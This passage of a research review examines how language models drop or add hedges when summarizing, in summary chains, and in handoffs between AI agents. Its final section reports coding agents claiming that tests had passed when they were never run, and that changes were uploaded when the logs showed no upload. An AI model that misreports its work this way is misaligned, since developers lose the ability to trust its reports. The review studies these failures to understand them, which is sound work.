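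Genre can't fully explain why models change the certainty of findings. Human journalists writing about the same findings changed it less often than the models did, and the models also changed it in paraphrases, which don't call for a new genre. Du and colleagues suggest that models learn to drop hedges from training data in which writers removed them for simplicity, but they did not test this.

### The model's own view of a claim

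Models don't appear to strengthen the claims they agree with and weaken those they reject. Belem and colleagues asked models about each scientific finding and combined whether the model supported the finding and how certain its answer was into one score. They then compared the scores with the direction and size of the changes in certainty. The correlation (Kendall's tau-b) was about −0.1, but it should have been clearly positive if the models' opinions had driven the changes.

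The result counts against the model's opinion as a major cause. But errors by the judge that scored the changes would make a real correlation look weaker, and a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what influences its rewriting.

### Recognizing a hedge

A model that misreads a hedge will have trouble preserving it. Du and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 snippets from their clinical documents, 100 for each of their five levels of certainty. The prompt defined the levels. For each snippet, the model had to quote the words that showed how certain the doctor was about a named condition, then choose the level.

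The model chose correctly 78.4% of the time. But when it summarized documents for clinicians with the plain prompt, only 46% of the claims it retained stayed at their original level.

The gap suggests that the model often recognizes a hedge and drops it anyway. A summary has to be short and readable as well as faithful, and the plain prompt did not mention uncertainty. Du and colleagues conclude that models drop hedges because they don't prioritize uncertainty when condensing a text. When they told the models to preserve hedged statements, more claims kept their original level of certainty, which would be hard to explain if the models couldn't recognize hedges.

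The case is weaker for some hedges than for others. The table gives Gemini's F1 score, out of 100, for each level. The score combines how many examples of the level Gemini found with how often it was right when it chose that level.

| Level | One snippet at a time | Two to five snippets together |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Probable | 72.2 | 82.7 |
| Possible | 67.0 | 76.2 |
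| Indeterminate | 83.1 | 79.9 |
| Non-asserted | 76.1 | 71.3 |

Plain denials raise the 78% average, and the model did worst on "possible" and "probable", the hedges doctors use for diagnoses they are still considering. Some of the changes in its summaries could therefore be misreadings.

But a model that took "possible pneumonia" to mean "probable pneumonia" would likely write "probable pneumonia". Such partial shifts towards certainty affected only 5% of the claims that Gemini retained in its clinician summaries. Another 38% lost their hedge or denial altogether, and confusion between two neighbouring levels of certainty doesn't explain that.

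The benchmark's labelling errors may also have lowered the scores, because even a perfect reader would disagree with some of the labels.

Reading one snippet, however, is much easier than keeping track of a dozen conditions in a long record. Accuracy stayed at about 81% when the model had to classify several snippets together, but five snippets contain far less text than a hospital record. A model could recognize each hedge in isolation and lose track of some while summarizing. Du and colleagues also tested only one model. Their results suggest that hedges are dropped more because of the model's priorities than because of poor comprehension, but they don't rule out difficulty keeping track of many claims.

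### Choosing an equally strong hedge

A model may also recognize a hedge but replace it with a stronger or weaker one. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models choose words for degrees of doubt. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions of an event such as a flood. The model chose one of seven phrases to describe how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven to describe how uncertain the prediction was.

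Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models usually gave the same answer to the same prompt, but the phrases they chose to describe numbers did not reliably follow the order of those numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving the models the relevant statistics directly did not solve this, so the researchers attribute the problem to the step of turning numbers into words. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because most of the models were small and a summarizer starts from words instead of numbers.

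Models also hedge their own answers inconsistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* covers 13 models and 11 sets of questions. The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a statement by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all the statements containing a given hedge.

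Within one set of questions, each hedge corresponded to a fairly stable level of confidence. Across sets, the level shifted more, and different hedges had similar average confidence. The hedges' ranking looked consistent across sets largely because it included statements with no hedge. When the researchers removed those statements, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

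Training can probably make a model's hedges match its confidence better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites evidence that a method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this. The method adds a suitable hedge to each of the model's statements and then trains the model on the results.

If models are equally loose with hedges when they rewrite, they could turn "suggests" into "indicates", but random substitutions should weaken claims about as often as they strengthen them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did roughly that with single scientific findings. Most of the other models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, which random substitution doesn't explain.

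Models don't avoid cautious language in general. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by models with 150 by people. The models' texts had twice the density of "performed hesitancy", wording that sounds uncertain but isn't tied to any evidence. However, the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors wrote for magazines and websites without that instruction. The instruction may account for much of the difference.

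### Training on preferences

After training a base model to predict text and fine-tuning it on examples of good responses, many developers train it on preferences. In one common method, people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people or reward models score responses lower for expressing doubt, the language model will learn to avoid expressing it, and could do the same in summaries.

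Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found early evidence of such a penalty. They compared three models from the GPT-3 family on multiple-choice questions. The base model and the fine-tuned model expressed doubt more often than strong certainty, while the model trained on preferences expressed strong certainty more often. They also used an open reward model to score an answer about a country's capital, varying how the answer began. Plain beginnings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

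The human choices used to train that reward model showed a milder pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred, while emphatic phrases like "I'm certain" appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. Because both were slightly more common in rejected texts, training on these choices would encourage plain statements, like those a summary produces when it drops "may" from a tentative claim.

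These models are now old, but newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one Zhou and colleagues used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

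Both studies concern doubt about a model's own answer, whereas a "may" in a summary reports an author's doubt. A reward model could penalize "I'm not entirely sure" without penalizing that "may". Reward models also don't always favour precise, firm statements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they preferred vague statements more often than people did.

Comparing the same model before and after this training is a better way to find the cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five such pairs on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which a model gave an average word probability of at least 0.95. The trained versions produced 10 to 35 times as many as the base versions. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. The increase was smaller but still at least fourfold when the trained models received prompts without the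 usual chat formatting.

This measures how strongly a model favours its next word, not how certain the text sounds, so a model can write "may" with a probability of 0.99. The study shows that training changes the model's confidence in its next word, but not that it removes hedges.

Two other comparisons give mixed support. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how the wording of a question sways a model's answer. One effect, the "confidence gap", was absent from the base models of four open projects but present in all four final versions. But *MetaFaith* (2025) reports no change in how well Tulu 3 8B's wording matched its confidence, with an average score of 0.40 both before and after preference training. None of these studies tested rewriting.

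### Newer models that add doubt

Some recent models add qualifiers, which doesn't fit the idea that training simply makes models state claims more firmly. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The prompt said that each paragraph should hold up under peer review. They then counted the qualifications that the original paragraph did not support.

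In paragraphs that analysed results, the authors' originals contained 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. Two PhD students checked its revisions against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

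When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the authors did. When it asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning review, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when the prompt mentioned review. The same model can therefore leave claims alone or add doubts to them, depending on the instruction. It is plausible that a request for a news story pushes a model towards certainty in a similar way, because the model adapts to what the user seems to want.

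The study doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra keeps existing hedges. It counts only the doubts a model adds, so a model could have a low count for polishing and still drop some of the authors' hedges. Computer science authors may also have stated their claims firmly to begin with, which leaves more room to soften them.

Preference training could still be involved. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to revisions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and that removing only the added qualifications lowered those scores. A developer who used such reviewers to score responses in training could teach a model to add doubt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened with GPT-6 Astra.

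### Experiments that could separate the causes

The evidence so far makes the model's own opinion an unlikely cause and shows that shortening is only part of the explanation. It doesn't distinguish between the effects of genre conventions, familiar wording and preference training. Any of the three could turn "may be strongest" into "is strongest", and researchers can't tell which one did from the final model alone.

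The most useful experiment would give the same rewriting task to a base model and to its versions from each later stage of training. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are suitable because their developers have published those versions. Researchers would ask for both paraphrases and news stories, limit the length in some conditions, and include findings from before and after the training data ends, because each cause would produce a different result.

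| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pressure to shorten | Every version loses more hedges when the length limit is tighter. |
| Genre conventions | The base model already loses more hedges in news than in paraphrases. |
| Familiar wording | Every version loses more hedges from older findings than from newer ones. |
| Preference training | Losses rise sharply between the fine-tuned version and the one trained on preferences. |

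Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the prompt would need a few worked examples of rewriting. The trained versions would have to receive the same prompt, without chat formatting, or a difference in format could look like an effect of training. The examples would need care, since a base model may keep or drop hedges depending on whether the examples do.

A second experiment could test the penalty on doubt directly. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced this penalty by removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation of a text. Researchers could train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and compare their summaries. If the second copy kept more of the source's hedges, the penalty would be at least part of the cause. If it didn't, the correction might be too narrow to show the effect,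 because Fein and colleagues built it from answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", not from sentences in which an author writes "may".

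## Summaries made from earlier summaries

A journalist may ask a chatbot to shorten a press release that another model wrote from an abstract, and an AI agent may continue a long task from a summary of an earlier summary. Even a model that usually keeps hedges could lose most of them over several rounds of summarizing, because each round can remove some of the hedges that remain.

### A constant rate of loss

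Suppose that each pass keeps a given hedge with probability $r$, and that a lost hedge never comes back. The chance that the hedge survives $n$ passes is

$$S(n) = r^n$$

The half-life is the number of passes after which half of the hedges have gone:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}$$

| Hedges kept at each pass | Half-life in passes | Left after 5 passes | Left after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
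| 50% | 1 | 3% | about one in a million |
| 80% | 3.1 | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 13.5 | 77% | 36% |

Small differences in how many hedges models keep grow quickly in a long chain of summaries. A model that keeps 90% of hedges at each pass has 12% of them left after 20 passes, while one that keeps 95% has 36% left. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, found a similar sensitivity in a mathematical model of learners who pass on their beliefs through messages of limited capacity.

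The formula treats all hedges as equally easy to lose and every pass as equally risky. Neither assumption holds up well in experiments.

### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had each of their five models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for up to five passes. The judge compared every version with the original sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one pass and 40% after five. The share of sentences that had become less certain hardly changed from pass to pass, and it stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

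If Claude had firmed up 20% of the remaining sentences at each pass, the total after five would have been

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The real figure is much lower. The scientific findings fit the formula even less well, because most of the change in both directions came in the first pass and the rates then levelled off.

Part of the gap comes from what the percentages count. Half of the X-ray sentences were confident ones, with few hedges to lose. If only the other half could become firmer, a 20% increase across the whole set would mean that Claude firmed up 40% of the uncertain sentences at the first pass. At that rate, the share of all sentences with raised certainty after five passes would be

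$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^5) \approx 46\%$$

This is close to the 40% that Belem and colleagues found, but it probably overcorrects. In single rewrites, the models increased the certainty of only 25% to 30% of the least certain quarter of X-ray sentences, so some of the increases must have come from sentences that were already fairly certain.

### Fragile and durable hedges

Hedges may also differ in how easily a model drops them. Suppose that 14 of every 100 hedges are fragile and disappear at the first pass. The other 86 are durable, and each pass removes only 7% of those that remain. The share lost after $n$ passes is then

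$$1 - 0.86 \times 0.93^n$$

| Passes | Lost at a constant 20% per pass | Lost with fragile and durable hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 26% |
| 3 | 49% | 31% |
| 4 | 59% | 36% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |

The 14% and 7% are invented values that reproduce Claude's rates at the first and fifth passes, and other mixtures would fit equally well. A mixture can also reproduce the pattern in the scientific findings. If more of the hedges are fragile and the rest are almost permanent, the loss jumps at the first pass and then stays level.

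There is some direct evidence that summarizing removes some kinds of hedges more than others. In one setup in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, it significantly reduced conversational hedges but not formal ones. That setup tested only one round of summarizing, so it doesn't show that formal hedges would survive several more.

The model may also change the text less after the first pass because the text is already in its own wording, which would produce much the same curve. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting some chains with hedged sentences that the model itself wrote. The first pass should still remove many of those hedges if fragile hedges are the cause, but few if unfamiliar wording is the cause.

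Belem and colleagues suggest that certainty kept rising in the X-ray chains because the radiologists' sentences contain about three times as many uncertainty markers per word as the scientific findings, which gives a model more markers to weaken. They present this as a possible contributor, since the two sets of sentences differ in many other ways.

### Loss by degrees

A hedge can also weaken before it disappears. In one X-ray chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In another, "could represent" later became "are suggested by" and finally "is evidenced by". The survival formula can't describe this gradual weakening because it treats a hedge as either present or absent.

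The rates similarly don't measure how much a finding changed. A finding that became slightly firmer at the first pass already counts as changed, so becoming much firmer later doesn't affect the rate. This probably happened in some of the scientific chains. The judge's scores had moved further towards certainty after five passes than after one, even though the share of changed findings had levelled off.

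Once an X-ray sentence had become firmer than the original, it rarely went back. Sentences that had become less certain were more likely to change again, and some later became firmer than the original. The score for overall similarity in meaning between the rewrites and their sources stayed high throughout, so a developer who monitored only that score would have little warning of these changes.

### One hundred passes

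Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. For each source text, they ran 100 chains of 100 passes each. At each pass, the model received only the previous message and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

One source was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three public libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 of its details. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 passes. The number then held steady, and an average of 8.8 details (34%) remained at the end.

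A constant rate of loss can't produce this pattern. If 34% of the details are left after 20 passes, the formula predicts that after 100 there should be

$$0.34^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

That is about a tenth of one detail, so some details must be close to permanent. The half-lives of the different kinds of detail confirm this.

| Kind of detail | Half-life in passes |
|---|---|
| Place name, sum of money, quantities | more than 100 |
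| Vote count, dates, people's names | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, duration | 1 to 3 |
| Hedges and claims | 1 |

The half-life for hedges is based on only two phrases. A councilman who opposed the plan thought the timeline was unrealistic and the budget was "likely to increase", and the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities. The mayor's phrase is closer to a caveat than a hedge.

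Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the rapid loss of these phrases as certainty inflation, because the assertions that the phrases modified often lasted longer. Their own figures make this doubtful, because claims had the same half-life as hedges, and the claims they tracked include the unrealistic timeline and the competing priorities. It seems more likely that the model dropped the officials' objections. A reader of the final message would not think that the budget was certain to rise, but would not learn that anyone had worried about it.

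The instruction encouraged such omissions because a model that has to pick out the important parts will shorten the text. By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader restored none of the omitted content, as expected, since the model had never seen the article.

### Convergence on moderate certainty

In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most hedged version said that sweeteners "might be considered by some" as possible substitutes for sugar, while the most assertive called weight loss a "biological certainty". They scored how assertive each text sounded from 0 to 10. The versions' average scores started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 passes, all were close to 4.4, and the highest and lowest were 0.60 points apart.

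Researchers who study how culture spreads call such an end point an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, estimated attractors in chains of 50 passes by fitting a straight line:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

The differences between the initial texts persist if the slope $s$ is near 1, whereas the texts end up alike wherever they started if it is near 0. The sweetener texts kept only about an eighth of their original spread, which indicates a strong attractor. Perez and colleagues measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not certainty. They found that open-ended tasks, such as continuing a text, pulled texts more strongly towards an attractor than rephrasing did.

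The four hedged sweetener texts rose by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five assertive ones fell by 1.29 to 2.60. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model penalizes overclaiming more than excessive hedging. A simpler explanation is that scores moved toward 4.4 and the assertive texts started further from it. The highest started 2.8 points above 4.4, and the lowest started 2.0 below.

Movement in both directions is compatible with the inflation that Belem and colleagues found. In both studies, the models made tentative texts firmer. But half of the sweetener texts were assertive, and the most extreme called doubt about sweeteners "pure delusion". Researchers and radiologists rarely write like that, so a collection of their sentences has few that would soften as much.

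A summary that expresses moderate certainty still overstates a tentative source. All four hedged texts started below 4.4, even the most mildly hedged, which said that replacing sugar "typically facilitates" a reduction in calories. If the evidence justified only the most hedged version, the final text overstated the evidence, although readers found the final text more credible than the original.

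A single attractor can't account for all the results, though. If every text drifted towards moderate certainty, confident X-ray sentences should have become less certain as the chains went on, but the share of less certain sentences hardly changed. The attractor may depend on the task and the kind of text. For example, a request for a news story could plausibly move findings towards a higher level of certainty than a request to pass on the important parts.

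The scores also don't show how the texts reached the middle. Ghafouri and Ferrara write that the model added markers of uncertainty to the overconfident texts, but deleting words like "absolute" and "undeniably" can also make a text less assertive. A model that only deleted hedges and emphatic words would move both hedged and emphatic texts towards plain statements. Counting the words the model added and removed would settle this. The study also covered only one topic, and no text scored above 7.2 at the start, so the scale may not distinguish well between very assertive texts.

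### Trade-offs and competing arguments

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested a balanced text on how organizations should manage access to personal data. It presented three viewpoints and concluded that every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 passes, 59% of the texts still included this conclusion. On average, fewer than one of the three viewpoints remained, and the rate of balancing phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand" fell by 63%.

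The model had often turned the disagreement into a framework, with numbered lists and advice on what organizations should prioritize. The model showed little sign of taking sides, and the average advocacy score rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a scale from 1 (balanced) to 5 (prescriptive). Some viewpoints recorded as lost may have survived in different wording, because the researchers counted a viewpoint as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords.

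The acknowledgement of trade-offs is a caveat, and it lasted much longer than the hedges in the library article, probably in part because it was the conclusion of the privacy text. The library hedges belonged to side remarks by two officials. A model choosing the important parts would naturally keep a conclusion and drop a side remark, and most caveats in research papers are closer to side remarks.

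A summarizer may also drop a qualifier to make room for other content. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent policy arguments through chains either alone or in groups of four. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when sent alone and 14% when sent with three others. Some arguments they classed as stronger lost nothing when sent in a group. Across all eight arguments, however, the difference in losses between stronger and weaker ones was not statistically significant, and none of the eight was a caveat.

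### Chains that lose very little

Information can survive repeated rewriting. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models short work briefs, each containing twelve facts such as who was responsible for a task, how many items it involved, when it was due and what it prohibited. The model was told to reissue the complete brief on each of six passes, in one of five formats. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. It lost none when told to write prose that conveyed every fact and kept names and numbers word for word.

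A much weaker model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%. Its losses depended on the format. When it converted the brief into a fixed set of labelled fields, it lost about a fifth of the facts in the first pass but only 4.7 percentage points more over the next five. It lost 21.8 points over the same five passes when it wrote free prose.

Zeng concludes that a chain loses a lot of information only if the model is weak or the task requires it to transform the content. This fits the heavy losses in the library chains, where the model had to select. It also fits the strong model's small loss, which came almost entirely from the first conversion of the brief, except in free prose, which drifted slowly by 0.4 points over the chain.

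Names and numbers are easier to preserve than hedges, because a model can copy "12 servers" exactly while rephrasing everything around it. A model that copies such details correctly might still change "may" to "is likely to". Zeng's results show that long chains can be accurate, but not that they preserve hedges.

Accurate copying also preserves earlier mistakes. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third pass, and the wrong name reached the end of 83% to 100% of the weak model's chains, depending on the format. Similarly, if the first summary changes "may reduce migraine attacks" to "reduces migraine attacks", an accurate summary of that summary will repeat "reduces".

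In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used small models to translate English texts into another language and back repeatedly. The texts lost facts faster through Thai than through French. One story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrote off a passing car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car received compensation. An early version in the same chain had added a qualifier, changing the car's value from £50,000 to "up to £50,000".

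More restrictive prompts and lower temperatures reduced these losses. At a temperature close to 0, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. But Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion in a single rewrite. Both results could be right, because with little randomness a model may soon settle on one wording and repeat it, and that wording may already be more certain than the source.

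### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

The last text in a chain is usually short, and any short text leaves things out. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of the chain by having some people condense the original abstract directly. Liu (2026) made a similar separation for AI agents in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*.

Liu built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. An agent that knew nothing about a game almost always failed, but one that received a 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeded. Each sequence had eight attempts, which Liu calls lives, and an attempt could score from 0 to 5. There were four main arrangements:

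- **Memory ($M$).** One agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- **Full record ($F$).** A new agent plays each life and receives the complete record of the earlier ones.
- **Notes from the record ($C$).** A new agent plays each life and receives a 300-character note. The writer of the note could read the complete record.
- **Notes from notes ($R$).** A new agent again receives a 300-character note, but the writer saw only the previous note and its own life.

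The letters also stand for the average scores over the last four lives. The total loss from handing over through a chain of notes is $M - R$, which splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The difference $M - F$ is the score lost by changing the agent, $F - C$ is the score lost by compressing the record once, and $C - R$ is the additional loss from compressing it repeatedly. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its total loss was largest, the scores were 4.24 for $M$, 4.29 for $F$, 3.47 for $C$ and 1.65 for $R$. The next table gives the three differences for three OpenAI models, each on the ten games where its own total loss was largest.

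| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra, without making the notes longer. It recovered only 40% for Terra, a weaker model that was also worse at summarizing a full record.

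The two higher figures probably overstate the usual benefit. Liu chose the games with the largest losses, and the chain of notes may have done badly in some of them partly by chance. Across all 56 games, Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it lost, or 61%. Astra's 82% is also high because new agents with the full record did better than the agent that kept its memory, which makes the total loss smaller. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of the 1.80 points that Astra lost to compression of either kind.

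Liu measured rules that agents had worked out for themselves, not hedges in a text, so the 70% and 82% are not estimates of how many hedges a summarizer would save by returning to the original. Some rules were lost because they became clear only after several lives. An agent that saw one piece of the evidence often didn't recognize its importance and left it out of the note, so later agents couldn't combine it with their own observations. A hedge doesn't have to be inferred this way, because a word like "may" is already in the source.

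The notes themselves show how new evidence changes the survival formula. When one of Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. On its own, that rate would give a half-life of about six notes. But each new agent also played the game, and 14% of the rules missing from one note appeared in the next. Ignoring rules that a note stated wrongly, the share of correct rules $x$ should settle where gains equal losses:

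$$0.14(1 - x) = 0.11x, \qquad x = 0.56$$

In the experiment, the share levelled off at about 50%. A model that summarizes only an earlier summary has no new evidence, so it has no comparable way to recover a lost hedge.

Longer notes also helped. Raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased Sol's score with notes based on earlier notes from 1.65 to 3.83, slightly above its score with short notes based on the full record. Liu suggests that the longer notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Under the 300-character limit, instructions to revise the previous note, or to list what the agent had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

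### Running summaries

Compacting an agent's history more than once creates a summary chain, because the second summary covers a history that begins with the first. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes compaction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary. It then shows the user a warning that accuracy may fall in long conversations and after repeated compaction.

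*ConCise* (2026) gives a formal argument about systems that search for information in several rounds and rewrite a running summary after each. Let $Z_k$ be the facts that the system confirms in round $k$ and $\sigma_t$ the summary after round $t$. If no later round finds the same facts again, the system can learn about them only from the previous summary. For every round after $k$, it follows that

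$$I(Z_k; \sigma_t) \leq I(Z_k; \sigma_{t-1})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. *ConCise* concludes that early facts decay as the chain gets longer. Strictly, the inequality shows only that information about them cannot increase. The loss at each step can be close to zero, as it was for Zeng's strong model.

*ConCise* instead proposes adding each round's conclusion to a list and never rewriting it. Later rounds then can't damage earlier conclusions, although the list grows with every round. But if the model leaves out a hedge when it first writes a conclusion, that conclusion stays too firm.

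The same limit applies to any method that avoids summarizing summaries, including going back to the source each time. In the X-ray chains, Claude had made 40% of the sentences firmer by the fifth pass. If it had paraphrased the original sentence every time, the share should have stayed around 20%. For the scientific findings, returning to the source would have helped much less, because most of the damage came at the first pass.

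## Doubt passed between AI agents and up to a person

When AI agents divide a task, the agent that runs into a problem is often not the one that writes to the user. A reader of the result may have reason to doubt both the sources the agents used and the agents' own work, such as whether they searched for the right thing.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an orchestrator whether to stock Drug A, the invented migraine drug. The orchestrator sends a sub-agent to look for trials. The sub-agent considers two search queries, finds little to choose between them and uses one. It reports back:

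> Drug A may reduce migraine attacks in adults under 65. The trial enrolled only 40 people. I found a second trial but could not open it.

The orchestrator adds another sub-agent's findings on price and sends the pharmacist a digest:

> Drug A may reduce migraine attacks in adults under 65, according to a 40-person trial. It costs less than the current drug.

The pharmacist then orders Drug A for every migraine patient, including those over 65. The table shows where each doubt disappeared.

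| Point of loss | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Never written down | The sub-agent could as easily have used the other query, which might have found different trials. |
| Written but not relayed | The sub-agent could not open the second trial. |
| Relayed but ignored | The trial was small and covered only adults under 65. |

A doubt affects the decision only if it gets past all three points. Suppose sub-agents write down 80% of the important doubts, orchestrators relay 60% of those, and readers take half of the relayed ones into account. The share that influences the decision is then

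$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 24\%$$

With these invented rates, an orchestrator that relayed every written doubt would raise the share only to 40%.

### Near-ties behind a decision

A sub-agent usually reports its decision without the alternatives it nearly chose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this makes weak decisions look strong. An uncertain choice reaches the next agent as a complete search query, answer or filled-in form, and that agent relies on it too much. They call this confidence laundering.

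In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. The table gives the probability the agent assigns to each query in two situations.

| Query | Clear preference | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| $q_2$ | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| $q_3$ | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Write $\pi$ for a column of probabilities and $\Phi$ for the rule that passes on the most probable query. Then

$$\Phi(\pi_{\text{clear}}) = \Phi(\pi_{\text{tie}}) = q_1$$

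The next agent receives $q_1$ in both situations and can't tell them apart. It may later notice that the search results look thin, but that is a new estimate of the risk and doesn't reveal the near-tie. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption is similar, because the recipient gets a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

A near-tie matters only if the alternatives lead to different results. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ would have found the same trials, the pharmacist doesn't need a note about the choice between them, and a digest full of such notes would be harder to read. A clear preference also doesn't guarantee a good query, since an agent can assign 0.95 to a bad one.

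Shi and colleagues tested how much of this uncertainty different hand-offs preserve. They gave a small model, Qwen-1.5B, questions that require several facts, and had it search the web before answering. For each question they collected 20 answers and grouped those with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 when all 20 answers agree and about 1.03 (using natural logarithms) when they split into groups of 10, 6 and 4. The researchers labelled each question as high or low in uncertainty by this number.

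A second component then had to predict the label from the answer alone, or from the answer plus a numerical uncertainty score, a written description of the uncertainty, or information from the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while answering). It predicted best with the hidden-state information. The difficulty ratings that came with the questions were a poor guide, because easy and hard questions produced a similar spread of answers.

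Shi and colleagues conclude that a single score or a sentence of explanation loses too much information. Their test doesn't quite establish this for scores, because the labels come from dividing one number, the entropy, into high and low. A score that reported the entropy would have predicted every label correctly. The test does show that the score they used was less informative than the hidden states, but only in one small model, which they chose because its uncertainty varied widely. Predicting that an answer is unstable is also easier than deciding what to do about it.

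Still, the test supports the point that an answer alone is a poor guide to how uncertain the model was. Shi and colleagues also report that every downstream model they tried was less overconfident when it received some signal of uncertainty.

### What coding agents leave out of their reports

Programmers who use coding agents often read only the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined how much of the work these messages cover by comparing them with logs of what the agents did. The data came from developers working on their own projects, and about 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

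The log lists every action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in the final message with at most one action. Across 5,115 sessions, the messages referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions.

This sounds alarming, but much of it follows from the length of the messages. The median session had 59 actions and the median message four claims. Four claims that each match one action can cover at most

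$$\frac{4}{59} \approx 7\%$$

of such a session. A sentence like "I updated all twelve test files" is also a single claim, so it would count as covering one edit.

Leaving out actions is different from leaving out caveats. An agent that reads 40 files to find a bug has no reason to list them, and its report could omit 95% of its actions while including every warning the programmer needs. A report could also describe every edit but not mention that the agent never ran the tests. The 9.4% figure is therefore little evidence of lost caveats. The omission rate is also a weak sign of bad work, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

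A more relevant finding in the study is that about 5% of the claims concerned things the agent had not done. This group would include both caveats such as "I did not run the tests" and reassurances such as "I did not change the configuration", but the paper does not separate them.

In some messages, the agent also claimed results that the log did not support. In one, it said all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it said it had uploaded its changes, but the log showed no upload. Both claims were firm and lacked the caveat the programmer needed.

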